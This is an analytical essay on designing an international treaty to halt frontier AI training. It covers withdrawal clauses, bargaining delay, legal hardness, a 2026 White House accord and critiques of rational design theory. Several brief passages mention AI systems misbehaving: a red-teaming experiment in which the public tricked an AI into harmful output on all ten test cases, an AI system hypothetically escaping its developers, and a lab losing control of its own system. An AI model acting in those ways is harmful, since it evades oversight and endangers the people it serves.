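They want barriers this high because they expect that if one country withdrew to race toward superintelligence, others might follow. The certificate is also meant to protect the departing state, which the draft leaves exposed to what Article XII calls protective actions. If there is credible evidence that any state, member or not, is trying to build superintelligence, a party may sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centers. Article XII describes these as a last resort after measures such as sanctions, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council reviews each action but need not approve it beforehand, so neither Washington nor Beijing could use its vote to block one.

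The drafters cite North Korea as precedent for pursuing a state after it has left. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on it after its nuclear test in 2006. The drafters concede that it continued its weapons program anyway. The example is discouraging for an AI halt, because the two states most likely to break one are far stronger than North Korea. If China left, the United States would have to threaten strikes on a nuclear power's data centers, and China might not believe the threat. On the scale of the earlier example, a penalty of 8 with only a one-in-four chance of being imposed would deter a state about as much as a certain penalty of 2.

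Scher and colleagues mention stronger devices that they left out of their text:

- The two governments could install kill switches in each other's clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips.
- New chips could need regular approval from several parties to go on working.
- Important AI infrastructure could sit in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left.

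These devices look more credible than airstrikes because a government can withhold a license without starting a war. They would also give each government leverage over the other's economy that it could use in disputes unrelated to AI.

### The exit clause while the treaty is dormant

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would impose an immediate halt rather than a standby one, and they argue against waiting. Nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities. If such a system already exists when the halt begins, governments must control how people run it as well as what they train, which requires more intrusive inspection. Waiting would also let AI chips spread and give governments time to build secret facilities. These arguments count against any treaty that permits training until a crisis, however strict its exit clause.

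Article XV would also work badly if negotiators copied it into a standby treaty, because few governments would sign. A party that wanted to leave before the treaty had ever required it to stop training would have to surrender its chips, while a country that had never joined would keep all of its chips.

If parties could leave easily during the dormant stage and the certification duty applied only after activation, any party that feared a halt would leave when one began to look likely. The notice period would keep some of them in. A state that gave notice in March would still be a member if the treaty became active in June, and the text could apply the full duties to departing members. But a state that saw the crisis coming more than a year ahead would still get out in time. To prevent this, the treaty would need a longer notice period, a faster activation rule, or both.

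### The bargaining problem

Even governments that want a lasting halt may find it harder to agree on one, because states bargain harder over terms they expect to last. Fearon models cooperation in two phases, in which states first bargain over which agreement to adopt and then have to enforce it.

His model has two possible agreements, and each state prefers a different one. For an AI halt, these could be a halt at today's frontier and a halt that begins once China has caught up. Both states prefer either agreement to none, and each waits for the other to give way. While they wait, each pays a yearly cost for the lack of an agreement, c₁ for the first state and c₂ for the second. If the first state values the two agreements at x and y, with x the larger, and the states do not settle at once, the average wait is

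(x − y)/(r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

years. As r falls toward zero, which means that the states care more and more about the future, the wait grows without limit. The table applies the formula with x − y equal to 1.

| Yearly cost to each state of having no agreement | Average wait if r is 10 percent | Average wait if r is 5 percent | Average wait if r is 2 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
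| 1 | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |

The second row is a problem for a standby treaty. Governments would negotiate it before a crisis, when going without a halt seems to do them little harm, so they would have little reason to hurry. During a crisis, delay would be much more harmful and they would settle sooner, but they would no longer be agreeing in advance. Supporters of an unlimited term can answer that the calm years are the right time for a slow negotiation, which is true if the talks end before the crisis comes.

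The waits in the table depend on the states having only two possible agreements. Real negotiators can usually compromise, for example by letting China complete a limited number of large runs before the halt begins. Fearon admits that bargaining theory makes no clear prediction in that case. In some models with many possible compromises, the states agree immediately however much they care about the future. In others, a state holds out to show that it can tolerate delay, so agreement again takes time.

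*Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) provides some evidence for this effect from a random sample of agreements across issue areas. Negotiators took twice as long to reach agreements without a finite duration as they took to reach finite-duration and other short-term agreements. This fits Fearon's argument, although states may also choose short terms for subjects on which they would have agreed quickly anyway. Negotiators therefore face a choice between a faster agreement and one that may last longer.

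A quick agreement can be a bad sign, however. Fearon notes that states have no reason to bargain hard over an agreement they expect nobody to keep, and that they may sign something vague for political purposes. Washington and Beijing could agree on a standby halt in a few months because both privately expected to ignore it. Long arguments over inspection and exit would at least suggest that each side thought the terms might one day bind it.

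Fearon also reviews case studies in which the fear of cheating played little part. Researchers found little evidence, for instance, that it hampered the talks at the Bonn economic summit of 1978. These studies are limited evidence against strict terms because, as Fearon points out, scholars mostly study negotiations that took place, and states seldom begin serious talks on subjects where they expect cheating to ruin any agreement. AI training may be such a subject.

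### Whether a series of short agreements would do as well

Fearon's dilemma would be less serious if the model by Busch and Koremenos applied to a halt, because a series of short agreements could be easier to negotiate and still deter cheating. In the renewal example, with δ at 0.8, cooperation holds as long as the chance of renewal is at least 62.5 percent. Two governments that renewed their halt almost automatically would behave much as they would under an unlimited treaty.

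Renewal of an AI halt would probably never be that routine, for two reasons. One is what economists call hold-up. A party that has spent money to make an agreement work cannot get it back, and its partner can exploit this when the terms are renegotiated. Suppose that China could spend 3 on tamper-resistant monitoring equipment for its data centers. With it, inspectors would let China use more of its chips, which would be worth 4 in the next term. If the terms are fixed, China gains 1 by investing. If the treaty expires first and the United States demands half of the benefit in return for renewing, China receives only 2 after spending 3, so it would do better not to invest.

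*On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) compares short-term and long-term climate agreements in a model where countries both emit and invest in green technology. Under an AI halt, governments could also make a more dangerous investment by preparing to race, for example by improving their algorithms. Doing this before each renewal could improve a government's bargaining position, because in Fearon's model the state that loses less from having no agreement can hold out longer and is more likely to get its way. The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research on algorithms because, on past trends, the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third of its previous level each year.

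An unlimited term does not prevent hold-up by itself. Fearon observes that states often reopen agreements by threatening to abandon them, as when the United States threatened its trading partners with tariffs unless they opened their markets further. If members could easily leave an unlimited halt, any of them could make such a threat at any time, whereas a fixed-term treaty with no right of withdrawal would at least confine the threats to renewal dates. A costly exit would make threats to leave less believable, which gives supporters of an unlimited term a second reason to want one.

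Elections are the other reason to doubt renewal. *Re-election and Renegotiation* (Buisseret and Bernhardt 2018) models talks in which one side may lose office and anything it signs becomes the starting point for later renegotiation. A draft of the same paper, *Reelection and Renegotiation* (2018), also assumes that governments cannot commit to a future negotiating strategy. This describes a treaty between Washington and Beijing fairly well, since only Washington faces competitive elections. The United States elects a president every four years, so a five-year term always contains at least one presidential election, and the administration that decides on renewal may have campaigned against the halt.

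A new president who disliked a fixed-term halt could end it by declining to renew it. To end an unlimited halt with an exit clause like Article XV, the president would have to announce the withdrawal, wait a year and give up the country's largest AI clusters. A successor might still not comply. Donald Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 after campaigning against it. But an unlimited halt would not lapse merely because nobody acted to renew it.

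Buisseret and Bernhardt find that the threat that an election will replace a leader can cause talks to fail in some circumstances and improve their chances in others. If Beijing expected the next American president to oppose any halt, it would have a reason to accept reasonable terms now, if those terms would survive the election. An unlimited treaty with a costly exit would give it more assurance of that than one due for renewal soon afterwards. If Beijing expected a more accommodating president, it could wait to negotiate with that president.

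## The case for choosing legal hardness term by term

A treaty need not be equally strict throughout. An AI halt treaty could contain an exact limit on training runs, a loosely worded ban on dangerous research, and only a promise to negotiate how the halt should end. On this view, negotiators should decide how firm or flexible to make each term, rather than the treaty as a whole. The vocabulary for these choices comes from the theory of legalization, which Abbott, Keohane and colleagues set out in *The Concept of Legalization* (2000).

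### Obligation, precision and delegation

Obligation is the extent to which a commitment legally binds the states that make it. A legally bound state must carry out its commitment in good faith even if its preferences change or its domestic law conflicts with the commitment. If it fails, the states it has harmed may demand reparation or take proportionate countermeasures, such as withdrawing trade concessions.

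Unconditional duties impose the strongest obligation. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, for example, makes an embassy's archives inviolable "at any time and wherever they may be". Escape clauses weaken the obligation, and so does wording that lets a state weigh its own priorities first, as the UN climate convention does. Duties to try, such as the duty of International Monetary Fund members to "endeavor" to follow certain economic policies, are weaker still. Texts whose signatories deny any intention to be legally bound are the weakest.

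A withdrawal clause also lowers the obligation, especially if the departing state alone judges whether it has good reason to leave. Under the general law of treaties, which Finke quotes, a party to a treaty that does not mention withdrawal may still leave, but only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. An unforeseen fundamental change of circumstances can also release a party, though only under narrow conditions. Finke thinks one likely change of this kind, for an AI agreement, would be a state outside it gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. If the treaty does not address exit, states would have to argue in the middle of a crisis about whether a party may leave.

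Precision is how unambiguously a rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is precise, and "do not drive recklessly" is not. Many treaty terms are so general that nobody can say whether a state is complying. The labor agreement attached to the North American Free Trade Agreement, for instance, requires its parties to "provide for high labor standards".

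A precise rule can be less strict than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues point out that a "drive slowly" sign may slow traffic more than a 55-mile-per-hour limit on a road where people normally drive at 50. Similarly, if developers learned to build dangerous models while staying under a computation limit, a vague promise to train nothing dangerous would forbid more than the limit would.

Delegation is the extent to which states give third parties authority to interpret and apply rules, settle disputes or make further rules. For disputes, it ranges from courts with binding powers, through arbitration and mediation, to ordinary bargaining. For rule-making, it ranges from binding regulations with central enforcement to a forum where states can talk.

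The three properties vary independently, so negotiators can set each one at any level. Abbott and colleagues sort agreements by rating each property high or low, which they admit is crude.

| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization rules on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Original competition rules of the European Economic Community | High | Low | High |
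| Arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security (1975) | Low | High | Low |

Hard law scores high on obligation, precision and delegation, or at least on obligation and delegation. Soft law covers the many combinations between hard law and no law at all. Abbott and colleagues give obligation the most weight and precision the least when they rank agreements, but they warn against reading the ranking strictly, particularly in the middle.

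None of these ratings measures how much a treaty demands or whether states obey it. Abbott and colleagues leave both out so that researchers can test whether legalization improves compliance instead of assuming it. They say that scholars still need to find out whether binding agreements differ much from nonbinding ones in practice, at least where delegation is weak. They offer only indirect evidence that the two differ. States word their agreements with great care, which suggests that governments think the difference matters.

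### Who interprets an unclear rule

National legal systems can manage with vague rules because courts and agencies clarify them over time. American antitrust law has relied since the nineteenth century on a general ban on conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Few international courts have that kind of authority, so states mostly interpret vague treaty terms for themselves. If a halt treaty simply banned training dangerous AI, without appointing anyone to interpret the ban, the United States and China would each judge their own models.

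Negotiators can avoid this by writing a precise rule or by appointing an interpreter. The founders of the European Economic Community did both in their competition rules. They knew that companies would fix prices, so they banned price-fixing by name. They added a general ban on agreements that distort competition, because they could not foresee every harmful one, and left the European Court to apply the ban. An AI treaty could similarly set a numerical threshold for large training runs and include a general ban on research toward superintelligence, which a technical body would interpret as new methods appeared.

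The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty has some of this structure too. It left the details of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Before a crisis, a standby treaty could likewise establish the duty to admit inspectors and leave the choice of cameras, sensors and software until later.

But whoever interprets a vague rule gains power from it. When governments met in Rome in 1998 to create the International Criminal Court, the United States asked for specific definitions of each crime because it wanted to limit the court's authority. Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, observe that precision, a sign of high legalization, may also be a sign of low delegation. A government that distrusts a future AI inspectorate therefore has reason to insist on exact numbers, even though a number for training computation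 goes out of date quickly.

### Why states choose softer terms

Hard law makes promises more credible. A government that breaks a binding and precise rule cannot easily claim that it misunderstood, and other governments may trust it less in unrelated negotiations. If an independent body applies the rule, the government cannot simply declare itself innocent.

This credibility comes with two kinds of costs for states. Contracting costs are the time and effort of reaching the agreement, including foreseeing contingencies, settling the exact wording and persuading legislatures to ratify it. Sovereignty costs are what a state gives up when others can limit or review its decisions. Both would be high in an AI halt, because negotiators would have to define research that nobody has done yet, and foreign inspectors might enter data centers that also serve the military.

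Soft law reduces these costs and can help states with different interests to compromise. Abbott and colleagues therefore do not regard more legalization as better in itself. They cite two of their members, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who argue that arrangements short of hard law may suit states with different interests best. They also argue that states mostly choose vague treaty wording on purpose, given their domestic and international politics, and that it is not usually the result of poor drafting.

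Uncertainty can be one of the reasons, and not only through the risk aversion behind conjecture F1. A risk-averse state dislikes gambles even when it knows the odds, while an ambiguity-averse state dislikes not knowing them and judges each option by the worst odds it considers possible. AI fits the second case rather well, since experts disagree about both the probability of disaster and what would cause it.

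In an invented example, a government is considering an exact training limit. One group of advisers thinks the limit has a 90 percent chance of being well chosen, while another puts the chance at 30 percent. A well-chosen limit is worth 10 to the government and a badly chosen one is worth −10. A general promise of restraint is worth 1 in either case. The table also includes an exact limit that the parties can correct later, which is worth −2 if badly chosen.

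| Term | Expected value if the chance is 90 percent | Expected value if the chance is 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Exact limit that nobody can change | 8 | −4 |
| General promise of restraint | 1 | 1 |
| Exact limit that the parties can correct | 8.8 | 1.6 |

A government that trusted both groups equally would value the unchangeable limit at 2, the average of 8 and −4, and so prefer it to the general promise. An ambiguity-averse government would choose the promise, based on the right-hand column. Both governments would do best with a limit that the parties can correct.

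However, the third row assumes that every correction succeeds. If failed attempts leave the bad limit in place, the ambiguity-averse government prefers the exact limit to the promise only when attempts succeed at least about nine times in ten. So whether a state will accept precise terms depends heavily on how hard they are to amend and whether another state can block the amendment.

### The ozone treaties

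The ozone treaties show how states can harden an agreement gradually. The Vienna Convention of 1985 was legally binding, but most of its commitments were general, and some did little more than encourage action. No independent institution supported them. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added detailed limits on the chemicals that destroy ozone, so precision rose sharply while delegation stayed low. The parties have since developed a procedure for reviewing how states carry out the rules and dealing with those that fall short. Abbott and colleagues think this procedure has had some effect on behavior, though it does not amount to a court.

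The protocol also provides a way to correct exact limits. Under Article 2, the parties can adjust the size and timing of the cuts for chemicals it already covers. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide. Under a rule the parties agreed in 1990, that majority must include most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, without further ratification. Adding a new chemical is harder because it takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

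An AI treaty could make the same distinction. The parties could lower an existing computation limit by vote, while a new kind of restriction, such as limits on how people run finished models, would need fresh ratification. Legislatures would then know roughly what they were allowing later officials to change.

The voting rule would be harder to copy. Under the Montreal rule a single country can be outvoted, and neither the United States nor China is likely to let other states set its training limit. Each would probably demand a veto, which would protect its sovereignty but make corrections less certain. In the example above, that uncertainty is enough to make a cautious government prefer a vague promise again.

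A framework does not always develop into hard law. Abbott and colleagues mention that the whaling regime stayed at about the same level of legalization while its substance changed, and that legalization fell when states moved from fixed to floating exchange rates.

### Precise limits before precise exit conditions

Finke's agreement reverses the ozone sequence by putting its cap in force from the first day and settling the conditions for relaxing it later. In the language of legalization, he makes the cap hard immediately but leaves the relaxation conditions soft.

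His discussion of possible relaxation conditions shows why the exit terms are harder to write. The parties could ask an expert council for one broad judgment, such as how likely AI is to cause human extinction over the next 25 years. That would be an imprecise rule with extensive delegation, and states might not accept it, since the council could be more or less cautious than they are or weigh unemployment differently against rogue AI. The parties could instead give the council a list of specific research problems and ask it to confirm when each is solved. That would leave the council less discretion, but the parties would have to know in advance which problems matter.

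A precise condition can also be met while the danger remains. Finke describes an experiment in which people tried to trick an AI system into producing harmful output. Testers with a financial incentive spent about 3,000 hours trying, and many succeeded on some of the ten test cases, but none succeeded on all of them. When the developers opened the system to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that lifted its limits after a fixed number of hours of testing might have lifted them too early.

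Finke's new organization only proposes the conditions, and the parties must approve them, so it supplies expertise but cannot end the halt by itself. This should reassure a government that fears a captured or careless expert body.

A standby treaty could use both sequences. Before activation no limit applies, so the parties could proceed as states did on ozone, making a general commitment first and setting exact numbers a few years later. By the time of activation they would need Finke's order, with the number already in force and the conditions for relaxing it still under discussion. Delay in the dormant period is therefore tolerable only if no crisis comes before the parties agree on the numbers, which took the ozone negotiators two years.

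### Scoring a draft treaty and a voluntary accord

Two recent texts on AI differ widely in legal form: the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, and the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which President Trump signed with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia.

| Property | Draft by Scher and colleagues | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | High | Low |
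| Precision | High for training and chips, low for research | Low |
| Delegation | High for most members, low for the United States and China | Low |

The draft uses the language of binding law. Each party "agrees to ban and prohibit" training above the limits and must prevent companies and individuals in its jurisdiction from doing it. The right to withdraw would normally soften the obligation, but Article XV largely offsets this by placing heavy duties on a departing state.

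The draft is about as precise on training and chips as a treaty can be. Besides its main limits, it caps further training of models that existed before the agreement at 10^23 FLOP. Each party has 120 days to gather its large chip clusters into declared facilities, must update its register of them every 90 days, and must give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Scher and colleagues justify such numbers partly by precedent, since the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A numerical cap also avoids disputes about what a qualitative phrase means.

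The central term, superintelligence, is much vaguer. The draft defines it as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, a capability nobody could safely test. Scher and colleagues therefore rely on numerical limits, and the parties presume that any unauthorized AI development beyond those limits is an attempt to build superintelligence.

That method fails for research, which has no obvious unit. The draft restricts improvements in training methods that would "significantly increase" capabilities toward superintelligence, and reasonable people will disagree about what is significant. The draft leaves interpretation to a technical body, much as the European competition rules left theirs to a court. The technical body also keeps a list of approved training techniques and can order a company to pause a run that shows worrying capabilities. The parties would write many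 other details later, in annexes.

The United States and China delegate less under the draft than other countries do, and for them the technical body is closer to an adviser than a regulator. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change the training limits at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. As members of the Council, the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions. Their inspectors must also approve in writing every training run between the two main thresholds.

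The draft requires every member except the United States and China to delegate a lot of authority. Bradley and Kelley count a grant of authority to a subgroup of states as international delegation, along with grants to courts and bureaucracies. By that definition, a country such as Japan or France would be delegating when it let Washington and Beijing change its training limits without its consent. The Council may invite other members to debate and may add new members, but it is not required to do either. These terms could make the treaty easy to adjust but hard for other states to join.

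The White House accord scores low on almost every measure of legal hardness. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* repeats Trump's phrase for it, "morally binding". Abbott and colleagues distinguish legal obligation from purely moral obligation, so the phrase places the accord at the bottom of their scale.

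The text fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary. It asks each company for four things:

- internal controls that monitor models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that stop models from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
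- a committee of independent board members that oversees all of this and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* calls the companies' responsibilities explicit and clear. The structural ones are, since anyone can check whether a company has a board committee, but the substantive ones are less clear because the accord asks for "robust" controls without defining them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord specifies no single testing method and no common auditor. The companies are to develop standards together in regular meetings. The deadlines they accepted in December made the accord somewhat more precise about timing, but not about the standard of performance.

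Delegation is low because each company picks its own auditor, which reports to the company's board and has no power to order changes. The Cato Institute, which favors limited government, sees letting companies choose their auditors as an advantage because it avoids government licensing.

A soft promise can still have legal effects. The Cato Institute raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, could act against companies that break public commitments. The accord also says that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time, which would follow the ozone pattern of a general commitment first and binding rules later. But even if Congress made every line mandatory and appointed a strict regulator, the accord would not become a halt, because companies could keep training ever larger models as long as they monitored and audited them.

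### Whether this view of law is too narrow

In 2001 the political scientist Martha Finnemore and the legal scholar Stephen Toope objected that legalization is too narrow a view of law. By their account, the three properties cover formal texts and institutions but leave out much of what makes law work, such as custom, habit and the sense that a rule is legitimate. States often follow rules that score low on the scale, and a high score does not explain why a state would feel obliged to comply.

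The main defense comes from Abbott and colleagues, who offered a working definition for research and said they were not trying to settle what law is. They also recognized that nonbinding declarations can change what states expect of one another and eventually become customary law. If they had built legitimacy or compliance into the definition, nobody could have used it to study whether legal form affects either one.

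This is a good defense of the definition as a research tool, but it is less help to someone drafting a treaty, who wants to know which terms governments will obey. According to Scher and colleagues, for example, Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues hope for something similar in an AI agreement, because a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. A halt would then depend heavily on a government that had never joined the agreement.

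Finnemore and Toope's objection is a particular problem for a standby treaty. If obligation grows partly out of practice, a treaty that nobody has yet had to obey will create little obligation, however well it is drafted. Regular chip declarations, trial inspections and rehearsals of the activation procedure would give officials in each country some experience of complying before compliance became difficult.

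## The case that design theory cannot guide an AI halt treaty

Supporters of time limits, of difficult exit and of mixed terms disagree about what a halt treaty should contain, but they all reason from theories of treaty design. Skeptics doubt that those theories apply, because political scientists have tested rational design mostly on trade, transport, pollution and other ordinary business between states, and an AI halt may be too different. Some of their objections, if correct, would make any prediction about a halt useless, while others would only make predictions less certain.

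Koremenos and colleagues derive their conjectures from four assumptions:

- States design institutions deliberately, for self-interested reasons, to advance their joint interests.
- States value future gains enough to sustain cooperation.
- Creating and running an institution takes time, money and effort.
- States are risk-averse and worry about what might go wrong when they create an institution.

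Nobody disputes that an AI treaty would be hard work to negotiate. The skeptics question the other three.

### Uncertainty without known odds

Koremenos and colleagues use "uncertainty" narrowly, to mean that a state cannot tell which outcome will follow from an agreement but knows the probability of each possible outcome. Many scholars would call this risk. *"An Imaginary Knowledge of the Perfect Truth" Meets the Risk-Uncertainty Conundrum*, for example, uses "risk" for events that people know well or can judge confidently, and whose probabilities they can calculate.

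Koremenos and colleagues invited the political scientist Alexander Wendt to criticize their project as an outsider, and he did so in *Driving with the Rearview Mirror* (2001). He objected that people who design institutions often face deeper kinds of uncertainty than risk, and in the extreme case know nothing about the future. *Uncertainty, Risk, Power and the Limits of International Relations Theory* makes the same complaint, accusing scholars of seeing security and political economy "in terms of risk only".

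AI fits Wendt's description better than most subjects do. A government considering a halt does not know how likely a model of a given size is to be dangerous, and it cannot even list all the ways AI might develop. Negotiators drafting an AI treaty in 2016, when the most famous AI system played the board game Go, might have written nothing that applied to chatbots.

In the earlier example of a time limit as insurance, the most a state would give up for the chance to renegotiate depended on the probability of a good or bad turn. Nobody can calculate that maximum without knowing the probability. But the state would give up something at any probability above zero, so F1 still holds in a weak form.

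The weak form also fails if the talks can collapse. In the same example, even a small chance of collapse made the longer treaty the better choice. A government that cannot tell whether that chance is 1 percent or 20 percent therefore does not know whether it wants a time limit.

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) concede part of this in *Rational Design*, the article that closes their project. They accept that their theory would be little help to states that knew nothing about the future, except by suggesting institutions that would reduce their ignorance. But they add that nothing else would help such states either, and that most problems are similar enough to earlier ones for experience to help. They also expect the features they recommend for risk, such as flexibility and central bodies, to be valuable under deeper uncertainty. They cite the United States Constitution, whose drafters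 did not foresee the modern country but included ways to interpret and adjust the text.

The Constitution is an encouraging example partly because Americans have had more than two centuries to correct it. If a badly written halt treaty failed to prevent one dangerous training run, the parties might not get a chance to amend it.

Nobody knows what a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2031 would be able to do, but governments have long experience with inspectors, vetoes, notice periods and one another. Wendt's objection therefore weakens predictions about training limits and how long a halt should last much more than predictions about who will inspect data centers or how the members will vote.

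### Norms, and the difference between explaining and building

Wendt also doubts that states always choose by calculating consequences. They may instead ask what a state like them ought to do, which political scientists call the logic of appropriateness. This reasoning could lead states to adopt rigid terms that F1 would not predict. Few governments would want a treaty against slavery to include an escape clause for recessions, however uncertain the economy was. If enough people came to regard building superintelligence as wrong in itself, governments might write an unconditional ban even if they were deeply uncertain about AI.

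Koremenos and colleagues agree that their theory does not explain where preferences come from, but they think norms and consequences are partly intertwined. A taboo against using nuclear weapons surely emerged in part because of what those weapons do. They also distinguish behaving appropriately from behaving well, since members of the Gestapo acted appropriately by their own standards.

Norms would undermine a prediction about a halt only if there were a strong norm against frontier training. Neither Washington nor Beijing treats large training runs as wrong in themselves, so this objection is weak for now. It would become much stronger if a disaster changed public opinion.

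Wendt's title compares rational design theory to driving with the rearview mirror. He also objects that explaining institutions is about the past, while making them is about the future. Someone building an institution needs to know which designs work and which values they should serve, and an explanation of earlier designs supplies neither. Koremenos and colleagues accept that both kinds of knowledge are important, and say that they deliberately set the effectiveness of institutions aside. They reject the rearview mirror comparison because nobody can test a theory against choices that states have not yet made, so past choices are the best evidence there is.

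This defends the theory well as a way to predict, but less well as a way to advise. If states do write more flexible treaties when they are more uncertain, that is a reason to expect flexible terms in a halt treaty. It is a reason to recommend them only if states usually choose well. Koremenos and colleagues regard their success in explaining designs as indirect evidence that the designs work. But they also say that states often do not know which design will solve a problem, and they describe the Treaty of Versailles and the League of Nations as tragic failures. The more often states make such mistakes, the weaker the evidence that their usual choices are good ones. Mistakes would be especially likely in a halt treaty because states have no earlier AI halt to learn from. Wendt's complaint therefore does not weaken predictions about the text of a treaty, but it removes much of their value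 as advice.

### What the theory leaves out

Duffield (2003), in *The Limits of "Rational Design"*, accepts the idea that states design institutions rationally but criticizes how Koremenos and colleagues developed it. One of his complaints is that they count only explicit, negotiated arrangements as institutions. This excludes tacit understandings, arrangements that strong states impose on weak ones, and rules that create something new instead of regulating conduct, such as the UN Charter articles that established the Security Council. He adds that they ask why institutions differ, when other scholars were urging more research on how institutions change behavior.

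He calls these limits largely a matter of choice, and most of them hardly affect a standby treaty, which would be explicit and negotiated. The exception is imposed rules, because the draft by Scher and colleagues would let the parties use force even against a country that never signed. Design theory might therefore explain the terms that Washington and Beijing offered each other but not those they imposed on other countries.

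Duffield sees a more serious weakness in the theory's list of causes, which omits states' interests, power, beliefs and existing institutions. He argues that these deeper causes produce the distribution and enforcement problems, so a change in any of them can change the problem. For example, if two governments both believe that the first to build superintelligence will dominate the other, they face a severe enforcement problem. If both believe that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders, they have almost no reason to cheat, even if the chips and the rivalry are the same.

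The list of conjectures also has gaps. By Duffield's count, the theory's causes and design features could be linked in 35 ways, and the sixteen conjectures cover fewer than half of them. In his table, no conjecture connects the enforcement problem, which is the temptation to cheat, with flexibility. This is the most important gap for an AI halt, because supporters of time limits and supporters of costly exit disagree mainly about how to weigh uncertainty against that temptation, and F1 covers only uncertainty.

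Koremenos and colleagues studied one cause and one feature at a time, and they acknowledge that this cannot capture more complicated interactions. They describe their work as one of several possible rational approaches. Their position is reasonable, but it means nobody can derive the right mix of terms for a halt from the conjectures alone.

Duffield is also unimpressed by the evidence. The project tested the conjectures in eight studies, and Koremenos and colleagues report that nearly 70 percent of the findings strongly supported the theory while about 11 percent strongly contradicted it. Duffield points out that five of the eight dealt with economic issues. The two on security examined the treatment of prisoners of war and NATO's criteria for admitting members. None of the eight was about a treaty that limited weapons. He thinks at most two or three of them could test the theory systematically.

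Koremenos and colleagues conjectured that states would restrict membership when the enforcement problem was severe. All three studies that examined this found against it, though two called for some qualification. Koremenos and colleagues point out, as a partial explanation, that if German industry dumps chemicals into a river and the Dutch suffer downstream, an agreement that excludes Germany achieves nothing. Likewise, an AI halt treaty that excluded China because it might cheat would leave the largest rival developer free to train.

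Koremenos and colleagues say in their defense that they wrote the conjectures before the case studies began, and so did not fit the theory to the findings. Duffield thinks further research could repair most of the faults he found. His criticisms are reasons to be less confident in any prediction about a halt, but they do not show that prediction is impossible.

### Halts that begin in a crisis

Koremenos and colleagues think that states today deal with one another so often that cooperation is possible on most issues, but they set crises aside as an exception. A skeptic can therefore argue that, by its own terms, the theory does not apply to a halt that begins in a crisis.

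Whether that is right depends on what a cheater could win. In the first example of minimum patience, a state received 3 a period for complying, 5 once for cheating and 1 a period after cooperation collapsed, so the minimum was 0.5. Now suppose a secret training run might give the cheater a decisive lead, worth 6 in every later period. If the run fails, cooperation collapses and the cheater receives 1 a period as before.

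| Chance that a secret run wins a decisive lead | Average payoff in each later period after cheating | Minimum patience needed to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 0.50 |
| 20 percent | 2 | 0.67 |
| 30 percent | 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 40 percent | 3 | No state is patient enough |
| 60 percent | 4 | No state is patient enough |

Once the chance of winning reaches 40 percent, patience no longer protects the treaty, and above that point it makes cheating more attractive. With a 60 percent chance of winning, cheating is worth 3 more than complying to a state whose δ is 0.5, and 11 more to a state whose δ is 0.9. The patient state gains more because it cares more about holding the lead for years. Koremenos and colleagues excluded crises in which the present outweighs the future, but a government racing for a decisive lead might cheat because it was thinking about the future. Their assumption that future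 gains can sustain cooperation fails in both cases.

If states are not patient enough to sustain cooperation, there is no basis for predicting that a halt will hold. A time limit, escape clause or notice period would help only if it also changed the payoffs. Inspections could do that. If inspectors caught enough secret runs early to cut the chance of success from 60 percent to 20 percent, the minimum patience needed would fall to 0.67 and the theory would apply to the treaty again.

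Fear of AI would also lower the payoff from cheating. If a government thought the winner had a one-in-three chance of losing control of its own system, and valued that outcome at zero, a lead would be worth 4 a period on average. Even with a 60 percent chance of winning the lead, the government would comply if its δ were about 0.91 or more.

A standby treaty would therefore have a much better chance after an AI accident than after an intelligence report that a rival was pulling ahead. If an AI system escaped its developers and damaged both the United States and China, leaders might come to fear winning the race almost as much as losing it. If American intelligence learned that a Chinese company was about to make a breakthrough, American leaders would instead become more afraid of losing.

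Koremenos and colleagues warn that a strong incentive to cheat combined with uncertainty about behavior is substantially worse than either alone, and either crisis could involve both. They mention that harsh punishments can sustain cooperation when the parties care little about the future. But after one side has cheated, both may prefer a new bargain to a punishment that hurts them both, such as airstrikes on data centers.

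A defender of the theory can answer that its conjectures concern what states write, and that states would write a standby treaty in calm conditions, when the theory's assumptions hold. This answer only partly supports the theory's predictions about the text, because Koremenos and colleagues also suggest that states will not spend time designing institutions they will have no incentive to uphold. Governments that foresaw a race for a decisive lead would then write no halt treaty, or would sign one for show. Those that did not foresee it might write the flexible treaty that F1 predicts and abandon it on activation.

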